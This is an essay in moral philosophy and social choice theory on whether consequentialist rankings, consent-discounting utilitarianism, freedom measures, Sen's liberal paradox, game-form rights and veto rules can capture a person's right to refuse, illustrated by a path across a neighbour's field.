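He argues that this does better than side constraints in three ways. It is simpler, because everyone should accept that agents have ends, such as keeping their promises and saving lives, and should pursue them, whereas a side constraint is an extra principle. It explains why someone who breaks a trivial promise to save a life should still regret it, since keeping promises was one of her ends. It also gives plausible answers without the elaborate exceptions that side constraints need. But Kantsequentialism needs a weight for each end, and choosing the weights may be no easier than choosing the exceptions.

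Portmore next argues that every intentional act aims at something, even if only at performing the act itself. If so, it is odd to forbid an act that would best achieve all the aims the agent ought to have. A defender of constraints can accept this and reply that A ought to aim at staying off the field because crossing it is wrong.

The remaining argument concerns cases where there is no fact about whether an act breaks the rule. Portmore's example is Lupe, who may have been too drunk at a party to make a genuine promise. If there is no fact about whether she promised, a constraint against breaking promises does not settle what she must do. A ranking can settle it by weighing her interest in definitely not having broken a promise against her other ends. The argument seems right about promises, but such cases are less of a problem for a constraint about consent. If B had drunk several glasses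 of wine before agreeing to the path, A must still stay off under a constraint against crossing without clearly valid consent.

Kantsequentialism also has trouble with the field itself. A wants to use B's land, not any aspect of B, and he would build the same path if nobody owned the field. On Portmore's definition, A doesn't seem to treat her as a means. Even if he did, he has 10 at stake and she has 4, so the test above doesn't show that she can reasonably refuse. Portmore leaves room for other grounds of reasonable refusal, and B's interest in deciding who uses her land might be one. He also thinks respecting people involves a disposition not to interfere with their choices. But a theory of consent would have to develop these points, since many refusals protect things that matter less to the owner than to the person who wants them.

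### Representation and explanation

Nozick called this kind of reconstruction "gimmicky", and the word plainly fits the ranking that the Footian Procedure produces. The modeller has to know that A isn't allowed to cross before she can rank crossing last, so the ranking can't be her reason for thinking that he isn't allowed to.

This objection doesn't matter to everyone who consequentialises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers who do it for practical purposes, such as Seth Lazar, who wants to use the ranking as a tool for applying decision theory to moral rules when the facts are uncertain. But the rule may not contain enough information for this. "Do not cross without consent" puts "path against refusal" last, but doesn't determine how far below the other outcomes it should be. When A is unsure of B's answer, as he was with the garbled voicemail, his choice depends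 on that distance, so the modeller must again choose the size of a penalty.

Dreier consequentialises for a different reason. He thinks that a rule and the matching ranking are the same view in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. But we can use the same method to restate utilitarianism as a form of Kantianism, by saying that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. Few people would say that this explains why pleasure matters. Two theories can agree about which acts are permissible in every possible case and still disagree about why, which Dietrich and List call the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content".

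The objection matters more to Portmore, because he does claim to explain. Ross and other critics of consequentialism have long held that it gets the order of explanation wrong. In their view, a broken promise is bad only because breaking it was wrong. Similarly, A's reason to prefer the outcome in which he stays off B's field seems to be that he owes it to her to stay off. In *Non-Consequentialism Demystified*, Nye, Plunkett and Ku (2015) explain how this could be so. They agree that there is reason to bring about good states of affairs, because it is fitting to desire them. But they hold that some fitting motives, such as the feeling of obligation, are simply motives to do or not do something. A's sense that he must not cross is such a motive, and it can give him a reason without any ranking of worlds.

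Christopher Howard adds that an agent-relative ranking bases the explanation on the wrong person. It seems to forbid A to override B because A should prefer to keep his own hands clean, which Howard calls self-indulgent. Portmore replies with a case in which you have given one man twice the lethal dose of a poison, and Yasmin has given a single lethal dose to each of two others. You have enough antidote to save either your victim or both of hers. Someone who cared most about keeping his hands clean would save his own victim, but Kantsequentialism can require you to save the other two. Portmore adds that a restriction can be based on a ranking that is in turn based on the victim's status.

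This reply answers the charge of self-indulgence. It shows that a ranking can depend on what A owes B, but not that the ranking is why A owes it to her. Suppose A had instead promised his mother never to cross anyone's land without permission. The ranking of what he may do while B refuses could be the same, although crossing would now break his promise to his mother. The modeller can show the difference by adding cases in which his mother releases him from the promise, or in which he crosses and then has to decide whom to apologise to. But to rank those outcomes correctly, the modeller must first work out who had the claim against him.

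## Can consent change how much a person's loss counts?

Consequentialising gives A a new ranking of outcomes. A more modest proposal keeps the original sum of gains and losses and changes only w, the weight on B's loss. The path then scores 10 − 4w, where w depends on her answer. If she agrees, w might fall to 0, because she has accepted the loss. Meacham's *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent* (2022) builds a moral theory on this idea. It focuses mainly on people who agree to be worse off, so its implications for people who refuse are harder to see.

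### Sacrifices that utilitarianism forbids

A parent can work overtime to buy her child a birthday present. If she does, her utility falls from 10 to 8 and the child's rises from 10 to 11. The version of utilitarianism Meacham discusses permits an act only if no alternative has a higher total utility, so it forbids the overtime, which lowers the total from 20 to 19. Yet hardly anyone would think the parent does wrong by working it.

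The usual explanation is that people may ignore their own utility but not other people's. Ted Sider allows for this by ranking acts twice, once by everyone's total utility and once by the total for everyone except the agent. In Meacham's formulation, an act is permissible if it comes first in either ranking. The overtime comes first in the second ranking because the total for everyone except the parent is 11 rather than 10.

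This fails when the parent can choose how much overtime to work. Suppose one week gives the figures above, and two weeks would leave the parent with 7 and the child with 12. One week gives neither the highest total (20) nor the highest utility for the child (12), so the parent may buy no present or the most lavish one, but nothing in between. The looser form of Sider's test, which forbids an act only if a single alternative beats it in both rankings, permits one week, but only because one week and two weeks tie at a total of 19. If two weeks left the parent with 7.5, the looser form would forbid one week too.

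Giving the parent's utility a partial weight doesn't help. With a weight of w on her utility, no overtime scores 10 + 10w, one week scores 11 + 8w, and two weeks scores 12 + 7w. No overtime wins when w is 1, and two weeks beats one week when w is less than 1, so neither full nor partial weight makes one week the best option. Meacham concludes that the parent should be free to decide how large a loss to ignore, which is different from deciding how much each unit of loss should count.

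### Effective utility

To make this precise, let MAXₛ be the highest utility that person s could have in the choice at hand, and let uₐ(s) be her utility if the agent does a. For each person, pick an amount vₛ, the largest loss of hers that the calculation will discount. Her effective utility is then

- MAXₛ − w(MAXₛ − uₐ(s)), if she consents to a and uₐ(s) is within vₛ of MAXₛ;
- uₐ(s), otherwise.

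The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Meacham sets it at 0 for a person who consents, so he ignores a loss of up to vₛ and counts her as having MAXₛ. An act is permissible if some choice of the amounts vₛ gives it the highest total effective utility. He calls this theory consent-discounting utilitarianism.

The parent consents to whatever she does, so the theory permits all three of her options. Each option ranks first if she ignores the right amount of her own loss.

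| | Parent | Child | Total, ignoring no loss | Total, ignoring parent's losses up to 2 | Total, ignoring all parent's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overtime | 10 | 10 | **20** | 20 | 20 |
| One week | 8 | 11 | 19 | **21** | 21 |
| Two weeks | 7 | 12 | 19 | 19 | **22** |

A theory that let people ignore only their own losses would give the same answers in the cases so far. It would give the wrong answer if the overtime also caused the parent's partner a loss of 2, which the partner was happy to bear.

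| | Parent | Partner | Child | Total, ignoring no loss | Total, ignoring parent's loss | Total, ignoring both parents' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overtime | 10 | 10 | 10 | **30** | **30** | 30 |
| Overtime | 8 | 8 | 11 | 27 | 29 | **31** |

The parent may work the overtime if she may ignore the loss of anyone who consents, but not if she may ignore only her own. If a manager has to approve the overtime in the one-parent case, a theory about self-sacrifice would also require him to refuse, because the loss is not his own. Shopkeepers and bank clerks would likewise have to stop people from making sacrifices they were entitled to make. Meacham takes this as evidence that the important distinction is between people who consent and people who don't, rather than between oneself and others.

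Meacham uses "consent" to mean ordinary agreement and asks what moral effect it has, whereas many philosophers define consent as the waiving of a right. He adds the usual conditions for valid consent, and leaves open whether the person must actually agree or whether it is enough that she would. He requires only the competence that makes someone morally responsible for what she does. Competence can't require perfect prudence, because then no competent person would ever agree to a loss, and the theory would reduce to plain utilitarianism.

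### Wasted and inefficient sacrifices

The theory permits sacrifices that help nobody. If the child would be just as happy without the present, working overtime leaves the parent 2 worse off and benefits no one, yet the two options tie at 20 once she ignores her loss. Meacham accepts this result, and it seems right that a parent may waste her own evenings. Peter Graham raised a harder case, in which a passer-by could save a drowning man at no loss to herself, but the man consents to being left to drown. Meacham replies that we naturally imagine the man as severely ill and so not competent to consent. He thinks that the more detail we add to make the consent competent, the more plausible it becomes that the passer-by may respect it. Competent people sometimes refuse life-saving treatment, for example on religious grounds, and many doctors believe they must then let the patient die.

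Another objection is that the theory permits sacrifices that achieve too little. If two weeks of overtime would instead leave the parent with 7.9 and the child with 11.9, the second week would take only 0.1 from her and give the child 0.9, but the theory would still let her stop after one. Portmore has argued, about a similar case, that such a sacrifice is unreasonably selfish. Meacham answers that if sacrifices had to be as efficient as possible, a parent who could pay for her child's university education by selling a leg might have to either sell it or give the child nothing at all.

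His answer defeats a demand for maximum efficiency. It is less convincing against the milder view that a parent who has already given up 2 should give up another 0.1 when it would do so much good. The theory avoids that view only because vₛ is an all-or-nothing threshold. When vₛ is 2, a loss of 2 doesn't count but a loss of 2.1 counts in full, so one week scores 21 and two weeks scores 19.8. If only the part of a loss above 2 counted, as with an insurance excess, two weeks would score 9.9 + 11.9 = 21.8 and the parent could not stop at one. Meacham needs a reason to prefer the all-or-nothing threshold, and he offers the freedom to decide how much to sacrifice.

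### Slote's arguments

In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote considered and rejected explaining self-sacrifice by consent. He argued that killing someone who irrationally asks to be killed is more wrong than that person irrationally killing himself, although he consents in both cases. Meacham replies that irrationality serious enough to matter here undermines competence. The request is then not valid consent, so it doesn't excuse the killer. He adds that a person who isn't competent can't act wrongly in harming himself, because he isn't answerable for what he does. Meacham admits that his intuitions about the suicide case are mixed.

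Slote's other argument is more relevant to refusal. Suppose Carla can spare Dev a short pain by taking on a longer one herself. Dev thinks this foolish and objects, but she is still permitted to do it. If she instead spared herself the short pain by giving Dev the longer one, she would wrong him. Dev objects both times, so Slote concludes that consent can't explain why only the second act is wrong.

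Meacham replies that how much a loss counts depends on whether the person who bears it consents. If Carla does nothing, she and Dev each have 10. If she makes the sacrifice, she has 5 and Dev has 11. She consents to her own loss, so she may ignore it, and the sacrifice scores 10 + 11 = 21, against 20 for doing nothing. If she harms Dev instead, she has 11 and he has 5. He hasn't consented, so his loss counts in full and the total is 11 + 5 = 16.

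This answers Slote, but Dev's refusal has very little effect in the second case. Plain utilitarianism would also have forbidden Carla to harm him, since 16 is less than 20. His refusal only stops her from disregarding his loss.

### What the theory does with a no

That limitation is general. An act is permissible if it ranks first under at least one choice of the amounts vₛ. If every vₛ is zero, effective utility is the same as ordinary utility, so the act with the greatest total utility is always permissible, whoever objects to it. This is an inference from Meacham's definition, not a claim he makes. In the case of the field, laying the path has the greater total utility, so A may lay it despite B's refusal.

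The full set of verdicts is as follows, assuming that A consents to whatever he does himself.

| Path's value to A | B's answer | Total with the path | May A build? | May A leave the field alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | No | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | −1 | No | Yes |

The third row is a success. B's consent permits A to build a path that isn't worth building. It doesn't oblige him to build, and it doesn't require counting his welfare ten times over, as Schefflerian utilitarianism does. But when the path is worth 10, B's answer makes no difference. Her refusal can never make an act impermissible when the total is high.

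The same thing happens when a person refuses a benefit. Meacham notes that his theory in effect ignores gains that people don't consent to. Suppose an operation would raise a competent patient's utility from 6 to 10, but she refuses it and consents to going without. Her doctor may ignore the 4 units she gives up, and then the two options tie and he may choose not to operate. But he may also count them, and then operating ranks first. So the theory permits him to operate against her will, which the requirement of informed consent is supposed to prevent.

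A modeller could try to strengthen refusal by letting w rise above 1 when B says no. To stop a path worth 10, w would have to exceed 2.5, and to stop one worth 20, it would have to exceed 5. A large enough weight would stop every project A is likely to think of, as a large enough penalty did, except where B would lose nothing. If A crosses B's field in winter, when nothing is growing and she is abroad, her loss is 0 whatever the value of w, whereas a fixed penalty would still apply.

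Meacham suggests a better way to fill the gap, though he doesn't present it as one. He remarks that his modification could also be made to a theory that treats rights as side constraints and otherwise maximises utility. In the combined theory, B's right rules out the path when she refuses, which corrects the second row of the table. When she agrees, her right no longer rules it out, and discounting her loss lets A build even if the total is negative. With the constraint alone, an optimiser would still reject a path that scored −1. The combined theory gives the correct answer in all four rows, but only the constraint gives B's refusal any force, so A still faces the problems of uncertain answers and competing vetoes.

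### Autonomy as something to maximise

An optimiser could put a positive value on people running their own lives, instead of adjusting the weight of their losses. *Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends this kind of consequentialism. It gives weight to what people want for themselves, even when it is imprudent, and no weight to what other people want for them. If a young man wants to leave a traditional religious community, it doesn't matter how many of its members want him to stay. But if a curse would kill them all when he left, their wish to stay alive would count, because it is about their own lives.

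This theory works well for the patient, since she does not want the operation and nobody else has a stake in it. It also explains why A should ignore B's neighbours if they would merely like her to be more hospitable. It helps much less with A, who wants the path for his own sake. His preference about his walk and hers about her field are both self-regarding, and a path across the field affects both their lives. To give B the final say, the theory would have to treat the field as part of her life but not his, which assumes she already has a right to keep him off it.

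The post accepts that if pushing one man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, pushing him maximises autonomy, since five people then get the future they want instead of one. Someone might object that autonomy requires us to defer to the man about what happens to his body. The post replies that it would equally require us to defer to the five about what we allow to happen to theirs. By the same reasoning, A should drive across B's field if doing so would stop five neighbours from overriding five refusals.

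The reply is fair if autonomy means getting the life one wants, but consent seems narrower than that. The man on the bridge can give or refuse permission for someone to push him, whereas no one needs permission from the five to stand still. According to the post, this difference is about causes and has nothing special to do with autonomy. On the same view, there is still a strong practical case for a rule against using another person's body without permission, because such a rule generally gives people more control over their lives. So the man's refusal should usually prevail in practice, but the reasons for this would disappear if breaking the rule reliably did more good.

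### Counting the options

Some economists value choice in a way that doesn't depend on what people want. They compare menus, meaning the sets of options open to a person, and ask which menu offers more freedom. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for such comparisons. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, state them as follows:

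- **Indifference between no-choice situations.** Any two menus with one option each offer the same freedom.
- **Simple expansion monotonicity.** Adding a second option to a menu with one option increases freedom.
- **Strong independence.** Adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they compare.

Each sounds reasonable, but the only transitive ranking of finite menus that satisfies all three orders them by how many options they contain. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle naive.

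Suppose A lets B choose whether to have a path. Alternatively, suppose he tells her that a path is coming and lets her choose only whether its gate is red or green. The axioms imply that she is equally free in both cases, even though she can refuse the path only in the first.

1. "Path" alone and "path with a red gate" alone offer the same freedom, by the first axiom.
2. Add "no path" to both. By the third axiom, {path, no path} offers the same freedom as {red gate, no path}.
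3. "No path" alone and "path with a green gate" alone offer the same freedom, by the first axiom again.
4. Add the red gate to both. By the third axiom, {red gate, no path} offers the same freedom as {red gate, green gate}.
5. So {path, no path} offers the same freedom as {red gate, green gate}.

If A adds a blue gate, B has three options and is, by this measure, freer than she would be with the right to refuse. An optimiser that maximised this measure would take away her veto and give her more gate colours to choose from.

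Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the problem to the first axiom by weakening the other two. He requires only that a second option never reduces freedom, and that if one menu offers at least as much freedom as another, it still does when the same option is added to both. The rankings that meet these conditions count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. With a limit of two, the blue gate adds nothing, but the red and green gates are still worth as much as the right to refuse. Foster thinks treating all options alike makes sense if we know only how many there are. Once we know what the person prefers, anyone who wants to ignore her preferences needs to explain why.

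Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom on similar grounds. Barberà and colleagues report that he imagined two cases, one in which he was allowed only to walk home normally and one in which he was allowed only to hop home on one leg. He would have one option in each case, but he thought it absurd to call himself equally free in both.

How the measure uses preferences affects whether the right to refuse counts. If a menu is worth only as much as its best option, "no path" adds nothing when B would choose the path anyway, and A could abolish her right to refuse without making her less free. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden instead consider what reasonable people might prefer in her position. They count an option as significant if at least one such person would strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu. By this test, refusing the path is plainly significant, while a third colour of gate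 probably isn't.

They would like significant options to increase freedom and insignificant ones to leave it unchanged, but these principles conflict with the first axiom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to a menu of only hopping must then increase freedom, while adding hopping to a menu of only walking must leave it the same. Both additions produce the same menu, so walking alone must offer more freedom than hopping alone, but the first axiom makes them equal.

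Foster's measure of "effective freedom" avoids the conflict by dropping that axiom. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every preference the person might turn out to have. If B might turn out to want the path or not to want it, {path, no path} offers more freedom than {path} alone, so the option to refuse has value even if she ends up agreeing. A choice of gate colours adds nothing if she would never care about the colour.

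All these measures assume that B gets whatever she picks from her menu. Barberà and colleagues point out that when people interact, each can often choose only an action, and the outcome depends on what everyone does. If A will build the path regardless of B's answer, the path is the only outcome on her menu, even though she was free to say no. An optimiser that valued B's options would therefore have a reason both to ask her and to honour her refusal. But it would have to weigh that reason against other people's options. If the path would give a hundred walkers a new way home, and B's veto counted for as much as fifty such options, the optimiser would build the path despite her refusal.

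## Can everyone's right to refuse fit into one social ranking?

A planner could give each person the final say over some matters, such as who crosses her field, instead of weighing B's refusal against other people's options. To go on optimising, he would need a social ranking, a single ordering of outcomes for the whole community, that respects everyone's final say. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that for some combinations of people's preferences, no ranking can do this and also respect the preferences that everybody shares.

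### Prude and Lewd

Sen's example has two people, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even more if Prude had to.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
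| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Sen sets three conditions for a social ranking. It must exist whatever preferences people have (unrestricted domain). If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it must rank that outcome higher (the Pareto principle). And at least two people must each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes (minimal liberalism). Here each man has the final say between reading the book himself and nobody reading it.

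1. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
2. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

The ranking goes round in a circle, and whatever the planner picks, something else ranks above it.

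The two pairs need not share an outcome. Suppose B has the final say between w and x, and C between y and z. From best to worst, B ranks the outcomes z, w, x, y, and C ranks them x, y, z, w. B's right puts w above x, and C's puts y above z. Both people prefer x to y and z to w, so the social ranking again runs in a circle, with w above x, x above y, y above z and z above w.

An optimiser that counts only utilities can't easily avoid this problem. Any objective that rises whenever everyone's utility rises satisfies the Pareto principle, so a planner who maximises a weighted sum of utilities accepts the principle, whatever positive weights he uses.

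### What each way out gives up

The paradox disappears if Prude and Lewd each care only about their own reading. But a right to refuse matters most when other people care strongly about a person's choices, so a planner can't reasonably assume they don't. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* finds a version of the same conflict in Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and argues that restricting people's preferences does not easily resolve it there.

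Sen was arguing against the idea that social choices should depend only on people's preferences or welfare. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", but each because of what he wants for the other. In a later rejoinder in *Rights*, Sen (1996) says the paradox can affect how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity" as well as which principles we accept. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell draw nearly the opposite lesson from a similar result. They argue that anyone who cares about fairness must sometimes favour rules that make everyone worse off, and they see this as an objection to fairness, not to the Pareto principle.

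Others blame Sen's condition on rights. Replying to two early critics, Sen observed that they did not question the proof, only whether his condition was the correct notion of liberalism. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has shown that letting people describe the same events differently does not always remove the conflict, even though Lewd may see literature where Prude sees filth.

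### Gibbard's waivers

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed keeping the Pareto principle and making rights alienable, so that a person's final say lapses when exercising it would do her no good. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, sets out his definitions. Suppose a person has a right to x over y. Gibbard's rule waives that right if there is some other available outcome z such that

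- she likes z no better than y, and
- a chain of steps leads from x to z, in which each step is one that everybody prefers, or one that somebody else prefers and has a right to.

Prude has a right to "nobody reads" over "Prude reads". If he uses it, Lewd can move from "nobody reads" to "Lewd reads", which Prude likes even less than reading the book himself. So the rule waives Prude's right. It does not waive Lewd's, because "nobody reads" is already Lewd's worst outcome. With Prude's right waived, the circle breaks and "Prude reads" ranks first.

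But Prude has not agreed to anything. The rule treats his right as waived because his preferences imply that it does him no good. He might prefer reading the book to letting Lewd read it and still refuse to bargain over what another adult reads, just as B, because of a promise, refused a path she would have enjoyed.

The men could instead make a real bargain, in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. To see how stable the bargain would be, suppose there are enough copies for both. This table ranks each man's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Prude's number first.

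| | Lewd reads | Lewd doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Prude doesn't read | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Without a bargain, Prude does better by not reading the book and Lewd does better by reading it, no matter what the other does. They end up at 2, 2, although both prefer 3, 3. The economist Ben Fine pointed out in 1975 that this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than they could have been. The bargain gets them to 3, 3, but each man then gains by breaking it, Prude by leaving the book on the shelf and Lewd by buying a copy.

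Lewd and Prude would therefore need someone to enforce the bargain. A contributor to Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) objects that saying the two men "agree" hides the fact that the state has to uphold their contract. Officials would have to check what Lewd reads in bed. The contract would also have to stop Prude from withdrawing, which ordinary consent would let him do. Trading rights can still be legitimate, since people sign binding contracts every day, but a waiver is stable only if it is harder to revoke than ordinary consent.

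Karni uses an example of Gibbard's to show another problem, which is that people can gain by misstating their preferences. Edwin would most like to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina wants to marry Edwin, and in Karni's version her next choice is to stay single. If both state their preferences honestly, Edwin's right to refuse her stands and they stay single. But suppose Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single. The rule now calculates that Edwin's refusal would lead to her marrying the judge, which he likes least, so it waives his right and they marry. Edwin can bluff in return by claiming that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself.

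| | Edwin is honest | Edwin bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Angelina is honest | Both stay single | Both stay single |
| Angelina bluffs | Edwin marries Angelina | Angelina marries the judge |

If both bluff, they get the outcome they both like least. Karni concludes that the result depends on the players' characters, what they know and how they negotiate, and doubts that an outcome reached through threats and cheating is just. Edwin can also lose his right because of a false statement by Angelina, even if he says nothing himself.

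Gibbard's rule doesn't produce a single ranking either. Suppose Lewd is away, so the only possible outcomes are "nobody reads" and "Prude reads". Prude can then refuse without risking anything worse, so his right stands and nobody reads. When Lewd comes back, the rule picks "Prude reads", although "nobody reads" is still available. No fixed ordering of the three outcomes gives both answers. Karni proves more generally that no choice rule based on one fixed ordering can combine Gibbard's rights with the Pareto principle and unrestricted preferences. He says that if the chosen outcomes are supposed to be the just ones, justice depends on what else is feasible.

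### Rights as permitted moves

Robert Nozick had suggested another solution in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. On his view, people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and any social ranking applies only to what remains open. A right therefore does not rank one outcome above another. Suzumura traces how Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden and others later developed this into a formal theory.

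The theory represents rights with a game form, which lists the people involved, the moves open to each of them, and the outcome of every combination of moves. B's right over her field is that she may agree or refuse, and that a path exists only if she agrees. Prude's right is that he may pick the book up or leave it. *Individual Rights and Legal Validity* (1996) notes that this approach makes no reference to preferences, whereas Sen defines liberty in terms of them.

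Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) use a counterexample to argue that Sen's definition often conflicts with our ordinary idea of a right. An example about refusal can make the same kind of point. B and C own neighbouring fields and must decide separately whether to let walkers cross. A path through both fields would be worth 10 to B because it would bring customers to her farm shop. A path that stopped in her field would be worth −10 to her because of litter and lost walkers. If she refuses, she gets 0 whatever C does. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that C will agree, so agreeing is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 to her. She refuses, and then C agrees.

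The result is a path across C's field only. B would have preferred a path across both fields, and the two outcomes differ only in what happens on her land. If Sen's condition gives her the final say over that pair, the social ranking must put the path across both fields higher. A planner who followed the ranking would therefore run the path across B's field after she had refused it, and would cite her own right as the reason. In the game form, she could accept or refuse the path and she refused it, so her right is intact.

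B was uncertain in that example, but even a person who knows everything can refuse what she prefers, as B does when she keeps her promise to her brother. Sen's condition depends only on which outcome she prefers, so it would count the path through the middle of her field as what she wants. The game form records her refusal, whatever her reason.

One of Sen's replies is that the conflict with the Pareto principle remains. When Prude and Lewd are each free to read or not, Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, though both would prefer the reverse. *The Liberal Paradox* (1996) examines several close counterparts of his theorem for rights understood as game forms. Sen's reply is correct, but the conflict no longer threatens the rights themselves, because the two men reach a definite outcome in the game form, even if a planner might regret it, whereas the planner in Sen's version has no best outcome to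 choose.

Sen also thinks that a list of permitted moves isn't enough on its own, because we have to look at results to decide which moves to permit. If A digs a drain on his own side of the hedge and it floods B's field, B loses her crop even though she can still make every move she could before. Whether the rules should let A dig the drain therefore depends on what it would do to B.

His other complaint is that the procedural approach doesn't allow trading one violation of rights against another, even when one violation would prevent five. Sugden (1993), in *Rights*, answers that there are good reasons not to make such trades if rights matter because they are terms on which people could agree to live together. B might reasonably accept rules under which everybody's refusal counts, but she has much less reason to accept rules under which hers stops counting once five other people's are at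 risk.

Game forms also don't guarantee that rights fit together. B's right to close her field and a walker's right to reach his cottage may clash if the field surrounds it, and whoever draws up the list of moves has to choose between them. Dowding and van Hees (2003) suggest in *The Construction of Rights* that if people could have only rights that everyone can hold at the same time, they would have almost none. They conclude that rights rest on more basic moral values and can't be the only basis of morality.

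### Unanimity and what it costs

Some decisions can't be divided into private matters. A village that shares a common, for example, has to decide together what to build on it. The nearest equivalent of individual consent is then a rule that nothing happens unless everybody agrees. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for this rule in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Under unanimity nobody can impose a loss on anyone else, so any project that passes leaves everyone at least as well off by their own judgement. People who stand to gain from a project can compensate those who stand to lose, to win their agreement.

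Buchanan and Tullock accepted that unanimity is hard to reach, and proposed that a rational person would compare two costs when choosing a voting rule. External costs are what she expects to lose from decisions others make against her wishes. These fall as the required share of votes rises, and reach zero at unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. These rise with the required share, especially when each person can hold out for a better deal. Suppose the required share is a, external costs are 100(1 − a)², and decision costs are 25a².

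| Share that must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 6.25 | 31.25 |
| 80% | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 100% | 0 | 25 | 25 |

With these figures, unanimity beats a simple majority, but an 80 per cent rule beats both. If decision costs rose more steeply, the best share would be lower. Buchanan and Tullock therefore applied the demand for unanimity to the constitution, which can then let smaller majorities decide particular questions. Agreement is easier there because people choosing lasting rules don't know which side they will be on in later disputes.

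Suppose B voted for such a constitution and 80 per cent of the village now approves a path over land she uses. She consented to the procedure, but it is a stretch to say that she consented to the path, which she is voting against and can't stop by withdrawing. The procedure may still give the village a right to go ahead, but that right would rest on the fairness of the rules, since she still refuses the path. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) finds a paradox similar to Sen's even when every member of a community has agreed to the rights in its constitution, although the paradox should be rare and do little harm if the constitution's writers chose the right actions to protect.

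Unanimity also favours whatever happens if nobody acts. That suits an owner who wants her field left alone, but not villagers who need a flood diverted.

### Thresholds and shared vetoes

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line*, look for a middle ground between majority rule and a veto for everyone. Their rules return a set of options to which society consents, rather than a ranking or a winner. The set may be empty or contain every option, and somebody else chooses from it later. In optimisation terms, the vote determines the feasible set.

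Each voter i has a utility function uᵢ and a threshold τᵢ, and accepts an option c exactly when uᵢ(c) ≥ τᵢ. The simplest rule passes every option that at least a fixed share α of voters accept. Dong and colleagues prove that approval threshold rules like this are the only ones that judge each option without regard to the others, treat all voters alike, treat two options alike if each voter values them equally, and never drop an option because another voter has started to accept it.

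A threshold counts refusals but ignores how they cluster. If 30 per cent of voters refuse an option, they may be scattered people with mild objections, or a group for whom it is close to the worst thing on the list. The disapproval veto core gives such groups some protection. With n voters in all, a group S blocks option c if

1. every member of S refuses c, and
2. the share of options that every member of S prefers to c is greater than 1 − |S|/n.

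An option passes if no group blocks it. The rule adapts the economist Hervé Moulin's proportional veto (1981), under which 30 per cent of voters can rule out about 30 per cent of the options, the ones they like least. Moulin showed that no rule can give groups more veto power than this and still guarantee that at least one option remains.

Suppose ten villagers consider five routes across a common. Seven like route 5 best, then 4, 3, 2 and 1, and accept routes 3 to 5. The other three have the opposite ranking and accept routes 1 to 3.

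| Route | Villagers who accept it | Majority threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | 3 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | 10 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 4 | 7 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 5 | 7 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The three villagers can block an option if they all refuse it and prefer more than 70 per cent of the options to it. They prefer four of the five routes (80 per cent) to route 5, so they block it. They prefer only three of the five (60 per cent) to route 4, so they cannot block it.

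The last column shows the rule that Dong and colleagues favour, which replaces |S|/n with the number of objectors divided by the number who accept the option. For route 4 that is 3/7, or about 43 per cent, so the three objectors need to prefer only 57 per cent of the routes to it in order to block it, and they do. The rule also blocks any option that more people refuse than accept, because the ratio is then greater than one.

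A serious weakness of the veto core is that it can give society's consent to an option that everybody refuses. Suppose B, C and D consider four options. Each refuses one option that the other two accept, and ranks it last. All three also refuse the fourth option, which each ranks just above her worst. Under the rule, one person can block an option if she prefers more than 67 per cent of the options to it. Each person prefers 75 per cent of the options to her worst, so she can block it alone. No individual or group can block the fourth option, so it is the only one left. Dong and colleagues describe this as a problem for Moulin's original rule. Their approval-weighted version avoids it by blocking all four options and returning nothing.

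A group's veto also depends on what else is on the list. Suppose someone adds routes 6 and 7 to the villagers' five, and everybody refuses both and ranks them last. The three villagers now prefer only four of the seven routes, about 57 per cent, to route 5, so they can no longer block it. Whoever draws up the list can use up their veto by adding options that nobody would choose. For the same reason, a single villager can't block anything unless there are more options than voters, even if one of the routes runs through her garden. The model doesn't take into account that the garden is hers. It protects people in proportion to their numbers, whereas Sen's condition and game forms protect them in matters that belong to them.

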